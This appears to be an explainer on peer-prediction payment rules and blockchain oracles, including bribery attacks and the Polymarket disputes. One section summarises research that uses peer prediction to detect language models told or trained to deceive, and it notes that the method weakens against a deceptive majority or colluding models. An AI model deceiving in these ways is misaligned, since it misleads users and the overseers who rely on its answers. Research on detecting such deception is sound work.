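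Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no payment rule can always make honesty pay more than voting on an irrelevant feature if the rule uses only the voters' reports and the organiser doesn't know in advance how their information is distributed. Of any two kinds of information that the rule can get voters to report, it must pay at least as much for one as for the other. The first might be the irrelevant feature and the second what the organiser wants. Honesty then pays no more than voting on the feature, and if honesty takes effort, everyone is better off voting on the feature.

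An organiser can remove some features, for example by numbering the items differently for each voter. An essay's length or the first letter of an app's name is harder to hide. The candy players found a common answer without talking, and people in a group chat could agree on one of these features with a single message.

### Checking some answers directly

Occasionally verifying answers gives voters a reason to look at the question. The organiser can add these checks to peer prediction by verifying each answer with probability p and using peer payments for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare this with paying a fixed amount for each unchecked answer instead.

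In the same example, looking at a question takes effort equivalent to losing 0.05 points. For each checked answer, the organiser awards points for agreement with the verified answer and subtracts points for agreement across different questions. An honest voter earns an average of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 points per checked answer, while someone who votes by item number earns nothing. If unchecked answers earn a fixed amount and a share p of answers is checked, looking at the question is worthwhile when 0.30 × p is more than 0.05. Checking 17% of answers is therefore enough, whatever the other voters do.

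With peer payments for the unchecked answers, a crowd that votes by item number earns 0.50 × (1 − p) per question. An honest crowd earns

0.30 × p + 0.18 × (1 − p) − 0.05.

The honest crowd does better only if the organiser checks about 60% of answers. The organiser would have to check 69% to make one voter leave a crowd that votes by item number. The peer payments counteract the checks because they reward each voter for staying with the group.

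To make honesty pay better than every coordinated alternative, an organiser who adds peer prediction needs at least as many checks as one who pays a fixed amount for unchecked answers. The paper proves this for all the suitable peer-prediction rules its authors knew of. It also reports that direct checks worked well for peer grading in a large university class over three years.

The paper's subtitle is "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They ask what share of items an organiser would have to check to motivate workers at the same cost as a given peer-prediction rule. They simulated 50 workers labelling 500 items, with five workers per item and prizes for the highest scores. The target was for workers to examine 60% of their items properly and guess the rest. Plain agreement and the Peer Truth Serum did better than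 having the organiser check 60% of the items, and Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than having the organiser check 50%. The determinant mechanism performed poorly because its scores are so noisy.

These results are compatible because the two papers assume different voters. The simulated workers choose how hard to work but always report what they see, so they never coordinate on an item's number. For such workers, other people's ballots are a cheap substitute for verified answers. Xu and colleagues also try to keep payments low, while Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown ignore the cost of rewards because they have grades and points in mind. An organiser whose voters can talk to one another should give more weight to the argument for direct checks.

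### Voters who care about more than their average score

Most of the guarantees also assume that voters try to maximise their average score. But a student may care only about getting an A, and a worker may need to stay above a cut-off to get more work.

On the lopsided questions, where "yes" is correct 90% of the time, the Peer Truth Serum pays 3.85 for a match on "no". An honest voter earns this payment on 10% of questions, while someone who always votes "no" earns it on 26% if the others are honest. Always voting "no" earns less on average (1.00 against 1.17), but it is the better strategy for anyone who cares only about the top payment.

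Under Yu's ranking method, honesty gives a voter the best chance of reaching any given score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) look for other rules with this property and find that no earlier multi-question rule has it without strong assumptions about voters' information.

Lotteries can fix this. If scores run from 0 to 4 and a voter scores 1, the organiser gives that voter a 25% chance of a prize. The voter then does best by maximising the chance of winning, which means maximising the average score. But with plain agreement, holding only one draw after 100 questions makes the reward ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to luck. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a draw for each recovers some of that sensitivity.

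The enforced agreement mechanism avoids lotteries for yes/no questions. The organiser sets a quota in advance, such as 74 "yes" votes and 26 "no" votes on 100 questions. If a voter says "yes" 80 times, the organiser changes six of those votes, chosen at random, to "no". The voter then earns a point for each answer that matches a peer's.

In the lopsided example, rewarding plain agreement gives an honest voter an average of 0.68 per question, while someone who always votes "yes" gets 0.74. With the quota, the organiser changes 26 of the always-"yes" voter's answers at random, which lowers that voter's average to 0.62. The organiser changes only a few of the honest voter's answers, and the honest average stays at about 0.67. The quota fixes how many answers of each kind a voter has, so lying can only put them on the wrong questions. This works for any quota, as long as seeing an answer makes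 a voter think a peer is more likely to have seen it too.

With three or more possible answers, the guarantee no longer covers every kind of voter. Honesty can still give the highest average score, but the organiser must know or estimate how voters' signals are related. In simulations with yes/no questions, enforced agreement with a bonus for high scores motivated effort more cheaply than the other rules. The simulated workers responded perfectly to the payments, but the candy experiment suggests real people may not.

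Yu's ranking rule does not require a quota or a lottery. It assumes that the items are interchangeable before anyone examines them, and that a voter's impression of any two items is more likely to match their true order than to reverse it.

Both guarantees apply to one voter who considers lying while everyone else is honest. With a quota of 50 "yes" votes and 50 "no" votes, voters who all vote by item number meet the quota exactly and earn a full point on every question. Voters who rank items in the order they appear on the page also agree perfectly. Yu's remedy is to shuffle and relabel the items separately for each voter, and to reword them if they are text. If this removes every feature voters could coordinate on, no other pattern of voting earns as much as honesty, except everyone reversing their rankings. But shuffling doesn't change an essay's length, so voters could still rank essays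 by length.

### Scoring and training language models

Language models can also be the voters. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to compare models' answers when nobody has the correct ones. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model is to give its answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

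log(probability after reading / probability before).

If reading the answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, the score is 0.69. An honest and informative answer should help the expert predict what other models say, and a misleading one should help less or make the prediction worse. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is correct.

In the main training test, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then collected answers to questions from 85 subject areas, scored them by peer prediction, and formed 120,000 pairs, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. Training the model to prefer the high-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, peer prediction worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers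 directly.

They also ran two copies of the same model, telling one to be honest and the other to deceive. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher for several pairings. Guessing would give 50%. The numbers in the models' names are their parameter counts, in billions (B) or millions (M).

| Expert | Mistral-7B answers | Qwen2.5-7B answers | Qwen2.5-3B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 72% | 79% | 80% |
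| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 44% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 67% | 65% |

In a separate series of tests, the method became better at detecting deception as the answering model grew larger relative to the expert, and it worked when the answering model was more than 100 times larger. Models acting as direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues argue that the method improves because a weaker expert can't work out the answer alone and depends more on what it reads, which makes the difference between helpful and misleading answers larger. The table only partly supports this, since Qwen2.5-7B was a good expert and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B was a poor one.

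Detecting deception is different from finding the right answer. Across individual answers, the best correlation between peer-prediction scores and correctness was 0.19, lower than the 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge model. Scores averaged by subject had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An organiser who used the scores to choose between general-knowledge answers could easily make the results worse.

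A dishonest majority is a problem here too. With four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model and Mistral-7B as the expert, honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

In most of these tests, the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. Their result is better evidence that the method can detect deception that a model wasn't told to attempt.

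The theory assumes that models don't collude, and the training test gave them little chance to learn how. The model trained on a fixed set of answers that other models had already written. It didn't spend many rounds adjusting its answers to theirs, unlike the candy players, who did so before they all claimed to have M&M's.

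## What if a false result is worth more than the reward for honesty?

Peer prediction assumes that voters care only about their scores. A voter who has bet a million dollars on "yes" won't risk losing the bet to earn a few extra points.

This problem is most serious on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep without a central operator. Programs on a blockchain can hold money and pay it out automatically, but they can't observe who won an election. They get such facts from a service called an oracle. In some oracles, owners of a digital token vote on the answer, and any of them may also stand to gain or lose money depending on that answer.

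### Paying enough to outweigh a bet

Larger rewards are sometimes enough. *Infochain* (Goel, van Schreven and colleagues, 2019) considers customers who report whether a web service was slow and receive compensation if the result is "slow". It proves that a version of the Peer Truth Serum can keep such voters honest if the organiser scales up the payments, which normally come to a small fraction of what a voter could gain from a false result.

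The payments can be small because one vote seldom changes the result. Suppose five voters with 80% reliability decide by majority, and each gains $1,000 if "yes" wins. If the other four are honest, they split evenly 15% of the time, so a false "yes" is worth about $154 on average to the fifth voter. When scores are calculated by subtracting agreement, lying lowers the voter's score by an average of 0.36 points in the even-odds example. A point must therefore be worth at least $427 to offset the gain from lying, and at that rate honest voters earn about $77 each. With fifteen voters, a false vote is worth only about $9, and honest voters need to earn less than $5 each.

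This reasoning fails if some voters act together. Three of the five can guarantee a "yes", so each gains the full $1,000 whenever the honest result would have been "no". One person with a large share of the votes has the same advantage. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) describes later work by Goel and colleagues, who add side payments between voters to offset outside incentives. Their results are stronger when some voters are unconditionally honest.

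### SchellingCoin

Blockchain developers began with a simpler rule, proposed in *SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014), that pays voters whose answers are close to everyone else's. Each voter first submits a scrambled version of their answer, to hide it from the others, and then reveals the original. The organiser's program sorts the answers and pays the voters whose answers fall in the middle half. If eight people report Berlin's temperature as 3, 9, 11, 11, 11, 11, 12 and 40 degrees, the four who said 11 get paid.

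The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. Two prisoners who must pick the same number from a list will probably both choose 100,000 over 90,215, because each expects the other to find it special. Buterin argues that the truth stands out in the same way, which is why detectives question suspects in separate rooms. But in any scheme that pays for agreement, a false answer that everyone expects is just as stable.

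Buterin saw several ways to exploit this. A group with 49% of the votes could announce a false answer in advance, and others might follow for fear of being left out. Voters with money at stake could also report a slightly false price while staying within the middle half. Rounding the price, or naming the exact exchange and minute, leaves less room for this.

### Truthcoin

Truthcoin, which Sztorc (2015) designed to settle prediction markets, adds a reputation that voters can lose. Votes count in proportion to each voter's holding of a token called Votecoin, which also entitles its owner to a share of the market's fees. The number of Votecoins is fixed, so a voter can gain them only if others lose them.

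After each round, the program arranges the votes in a table with a row for each voter and a column for each question. It then finds the main line of disagreement using a matrix decomposition, much like the spectral methods of truth discovery. Voters at the majority's end of the line gain Votecoins, and those at the other end lose them.

Suppose ten voters start with 10% of the Votecoins each and answer four questions. Seven vote identically, one differs from them on a single question, and two differ on all four. The program calculates how it would divide the Votecoins based on this round alone, then moves each voter's holding a tenth of the way towards their share in that division.

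| Voter | Share before | Share based on this round alone | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | 10% | 12.9% | 10.3% |
| Differs on one question | 10% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| Each of the two who differ on all four | 10% | 0% | 9.0% |

The method penalizes occasional mistakes lightly and consistent dissent more heavily. But it measures dissent from the majority, so if the seven were the liars, they would gain just as much.

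*Truthcoin*, the project's summary page, describes the weights as based on "present and past conformity". If everyone else gives the same false answer, an honest voter loses Votecoins. The page's claim that unanimous honesty is, in theory, the only equilibrium is therefore too strong if we consider only the votes.

Truthcoin's design includes safeguards outside the voting formula. According to *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (2023), voters decide a question only after enough time has passed for the answer to be well known. The miners, who run the computers that maintain the blockchain, can then demand a new vote if more than half of the blocks they add over the next week support a veto. Someone who owned 51% of the Votecoins could still break the system. Sztorc never launched Truthcoin, so these safeguards were never tested with real money.

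Votecoins are also tradable, so a voter's reputation may not reflect their past votes. The patient liar in an earlier section had to vote correctly many times before lying, but a liar with enough money can buy the reputation instead.

### Augur, Kleros and UMA

Three later systems also give more say to people who put up more tokens, but they resolve disputes differently.

In Augur, a prediction market, someone reports the result and puts up a bond in a token called REP. Anyone who disagrees can post a larger bond on another answer. If the bonds grow large enough, REP splits into one version for each possible answer, and holders must choose a version. In theory, bettors will avoid a market that gave a false result, so the versions backing false answers will become worthless.

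Kleros is a system for deciding disputes, such as whether a freelancer delivered the agreed work. It draws jurors at random, and people who stake more of its token are more likely to be drawn. Each drawn vote counts equally. Jurors who vote with the final majority share the fee and receive part of the other jurors' stakes.

UMA is an oracle that assumes a proposed answer is correct unless somebody challenges it. If somebody does, people who have staked UMA tokens may vote on the answer, with votes weighted by stake. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. The standard penalty has been about 0.1% per vote, so a voter with $1 million staked would lose roughly $1,000, which would do little to deter someone with a large bet on the result.

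Weighting votes by stake prevents the simplest Sybil attack, because splitting a hundred tokens among a hundred accounts leaves the total weight unchanged. But it also gives rich voters more influence than poor ones, regardless of how much they know.

### DeepThought

Di Gennaro, Italiano and colleagues (2022), in *DeepThought*, tried to reduce the power of large stakes by combining them with a reputation that voters earn. The weight of a vote is

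(α√s + (1 − α)s) × √r,

where s is the stake, r is the voter's reputation, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. Reputation starts at 1. It rises by one when a vote matches the result and falls by one when it doesn't, but never below 1. With α at 1, a voter who stakes a hundred times as much gets ten times the weight. A reputation of 100 also multiplies the weight by ten.

In the simulation, 20 users voted on 100 statements, all of them true. Honest users voted correctly with a fixed probability, and adversaries always voted "false". The table compares the average number of wrong results with that of ASTRAEA, an earlier oracle without reputations.

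| Adversaries | ASTRAEA, honest users 80% accurate | DeepThought, 80% accurate | ASTRAEA, 95% accurate | DeepThought, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 13.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 35% | 36.4 | 5.3 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| 45% | 60.6 | 68.6 | 37.7 | 1.2 |

Reputation helped a lot until adversaries reached 45% and honest users were only 80% accurate. At those levels, a typical statement gets about nine correct votes and eleven wrong ones. Whichever side wins the first few votes gains reputation and tends to keep winning, so the number of wrong results ranged from 8 in one run to 99 in another.

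These adversaries lied from the first statement, which made them easy for the reputation system to detect. The simulation did not include a liar who votes honestly until an important statement comes along.

The square root creates a new weakness, because splitting a stake across several accounts can increase its total weight. With α at 1, a stake of 100 in one new account has a weight of 10, but a hundred new accounts with a stake of 1 each have a combined weight of 100 if they all get to vote. DeepThought draws its voters at random, which makes this harder to arrange, but having more accounts presumably raises the chance of being drawn.

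Di Gennaro and colleagues counter this by making rewards grow faster than stakes, so a voter earns more from one large account than from many small ones. They also pay only the top-scoring half of voters. These measures deter voters who want the rewards, but someone who stands to gain a million dollars from a false result can forgo the rewards and open the hundred accounts.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

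An attacker who can buy other people's votes doesn't need to own many tokens. In 2014, Buterin noted that even a tiny bribe could, in theory, draw voters to a false answer, but he dismissed this as absurd in practice. In January 2015, he took a cleverer bribe much more seriously in *The P + epsilon Attack*, crediting the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

Suppose a scheme pays 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises 11 to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

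| | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote truthfully | 10 | 0 |
| Vote falsely | 11 | 10 |

A false vote earns more in both columns. Even a voter who is sure the bribe will fail should vote falsely, because the briber pays 11 in that case. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins, so the scheme pays the voters and the briber owes nothing.

Voters have to believe that the briber will keep the promise. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can vote for a losing answer, so the briber needs 5,500 in reserve. On a blockchain, the briber can lock this money in a program that pays automatically. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that every voting system is open to vote buying and coercion if anyone can join or if voters create their own secret keys on equipment nobody else has checked.

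The table leaves out some reasons to refuse the bribe. Voters may dislike lying, or may own tokens that would lose value after a false result. But a small holder's vote hardly ever changes the result, so their tokens will lose the same value whether or not they take the bribe. Someone with enough votes to decide the result has a much stronger reason to refuse.

Buterin points out that Bitcoin has a similar weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough people are altruistic that attackers doubt they would succeed. This is a fair reason not to treat the table as a forecast. But an organiser who relies on altruism cannot claim that the payments alone keep voters honest.

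### Deposits, appeals and larger juries

A deposit makes the bribe more expensive. If outvoted voters lose 1,000, the payoffs become:

| | True answer wins | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote truthfully | 10 | −1,000 |
| Vote falsely | bribe − 1,000 | 10 |

With 1,001 voters, the briber must now offer each one more than 1,010 and hold about half a million in reserve. Fewer people can afford that, but a successful attack still costs nothing. The deposit also discourages honesty once voters expect the bribe to work, because anyone who votes truthfully then loses 1,000.

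Sztorc's refinement raises the penalty when the vote is close. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) explains that at a split of 51 to 49, the minority loses all its coins. An honest voter in a small minority loses fewer coins, and a briber has to cover the larger loss from a narrow defeat.

Appeals let a later group of voters decide who was right in the first round, so a juror who expects an honest appeal has a reason to vote honestly. In Kleros, each appeal roughly doubles the jury, for example from 3 jurors to 7, 15, 31 and 63. A briber facing a jury of 63 needs a reserve of 31 bribes, compared with 1 bribe for a jury of 3.

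But the last round has no later round to protect it. If jurors expect the final jury to give in, jurors in every earlier round have a reason to give in too. Buterin finds the same flaw in an endless series of rounds, where a briber who actually pays for one distant round can corrupt all the rounds before it. A large jury doesn't remove the incentive in the table either, because each juror still earns more by voting falsely.

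Voters could also try to cheat the briber. If 51% vote truthfully and 49% falsely, the true answer wins and those who voted falsely collect the bribes. Together the voters earn a lot, but each truthful voter could earn more by switching sides, so the plan fails unless something binds them to it.

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) abandons the rule of paying the majority. It describes three designs in which a large coalition can still make the oracle report a false answer, but its members lose more than they could gain. This depends on certain economic conditions, which must account for the money at stake in the answer.

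### Splitting the system in two

If 80% of voters choose the same answer, you can't tell from the ballots whether those voters are honest or bribed. Buterin therefore concludes that the decision has to use information from outside the vote.

He proposes letting the system split, or fork, into two copies. In one copy, "yes" is the official answer and its supporters get the rewards, while the other copy does the same for "no". People who know the truth can then use the copy with the true answer and abandon the other, whose tokens lose their value.

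Nobody wants a split for every question, so one happens only if someone puts down a large deposit to raise an alarm. With a normal reward of 10, the deposit might be 500. In the honest copy, someone who correctly challenged a false majority gains 550, and each person who voted falsely loses 100. Someone who raises a false alarm loses 600. If users reliably abandon the dishonest copy, voters have no reason to join a false majority, because challenging it pays much more.

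That condition is hard to meet because users have to know the answer or find someone they trust, and an automatic program can do neither. Buterin suggests that programs follow whichever copy's tokens have the higher market price. An attacker could push up the price of the dishonest copy's tokens for a while, but would have to keep outbidding everyone else and would end up with nearly worthless tokens.

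A split also can't duplicate outside money. Two copies can record different winners of a bet, but a million dollars held by a third party can go to only one winner. Buterin accepts that the method works only if the system that splits doesn't control assets belonging to another system.

Augur's supporters decided to trigger a split on purpose. Omelchenko's *REP Jumps 50 in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* reports that the developer Micah Zoltu collected 200,000 REP to do this by imitating an attack. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus to Solve Prediction Markets Biggest Unanswered Question* describes a two-month window in which holders must move their tokens to the version they think matches reality, and those who miss it are likely to be left with worthless tokens. Settling a single question can therefore cost honest holders the full value of their tokens if they aren't paying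 attention.

### When corruption pays

A vote is safe from attackers who only want money if corrupting it costs more than the false result is worth to them. An attacker can gain from every bet the vote affects, so the organiser has to count all of those bets, including ones on other sites that use the same result.

Suppose an oracle's tokens are worth $100 million in total, and the owners of a fifth of them vote honestly while the rest don't vote. An attacker who buys slightly more than $20 million of the idle tokens can outvote the honest voters. The attacker then loses the scheme's penalty plus any fall in the value of the tokens they bought. With a 0.1% penalty and a 30% fall in price, the loss is about $6 million. A false result worth $7 million to the attacker would therefore be profitable, even though all the tokens together are worth about fourteen times as much.

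A higher turnout, a larger penalty or a sharper fall in price would make the attack more expensive. An attacker could reduce the loss by selling before the price fell, or by betting against the token. If conditional bribes work as predicted in the table, the attacker doesn't need to buy any tokens. An organiser should therefore base the comparison on the cheapest attack that could work.

A low token price can make a well-designed system unsafe for large bets. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* gives a price of about $0.78 for REP after Augur published plans for its new oracle. At that price, all 11 million REP were worth about $8.6 million. Even if an attacker had to buy half of them and lost them all, the loss would be about $4.3 million, although buying so many would push the price up.

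### Polymarket's disputed results

Polymarket is a prediction market that sends many of its disputed results to UMA's token holders. In March 2025, they voted on whether Ukraine had agreed to a deal giving the United States access to its minerals. People had traded about $7 million on the question. The vote settled it as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until the end of April.

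One large holder reportedly voted with about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket said that the result contradicted its guidance and its users' expectations, and that it was working with UMA to prevent a repeat. But it refused refunds, saying the market had not failed.

Many users called this an attack. A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other voters must have chosen "yes" too. Some may have believed it was the right answer. Others may have expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty, much as Buterin had warned that a large group could draw others to its answer. We can't tell from the voting figures which motive was more common, or whether the large holder had bet on the result, but we can see that a few accounts had enough weight to tempt others to follow them.

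A larger dispute that summer was over the meaning of "suit". Trading on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear one before July had exceeded $200 million. In June he appeared at a NATO summit in a matching black jacket and trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. UMA's voters settled the question as "no", and Polymarket said that credible reports had not reached a consensus.

Here it is much harder to say that the vote was false, because reasonable people disagreed about what counts as a suit. Such cases are common, according to a critique of Kleros on the Oxford law faculty's blog, because parties usually settle without paying for a decision when the right outcome is obvious. The disputes that reach a vote therefore tend to have no obvious answer for voters to converge on. Voters then have to guess how the others will vote, and a large holder's known opinion is an easy guess.

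In August 2025, UMA's token holders voted to let only an approved list of people and companies propose results for Polymarket's questions. This should reduce careless and premature proposals. But anyone could still challenge a proposal, and the final decision was still a vote weighted by tokens, so the change did little to stop a large holder from voting for a false result they had bet on.
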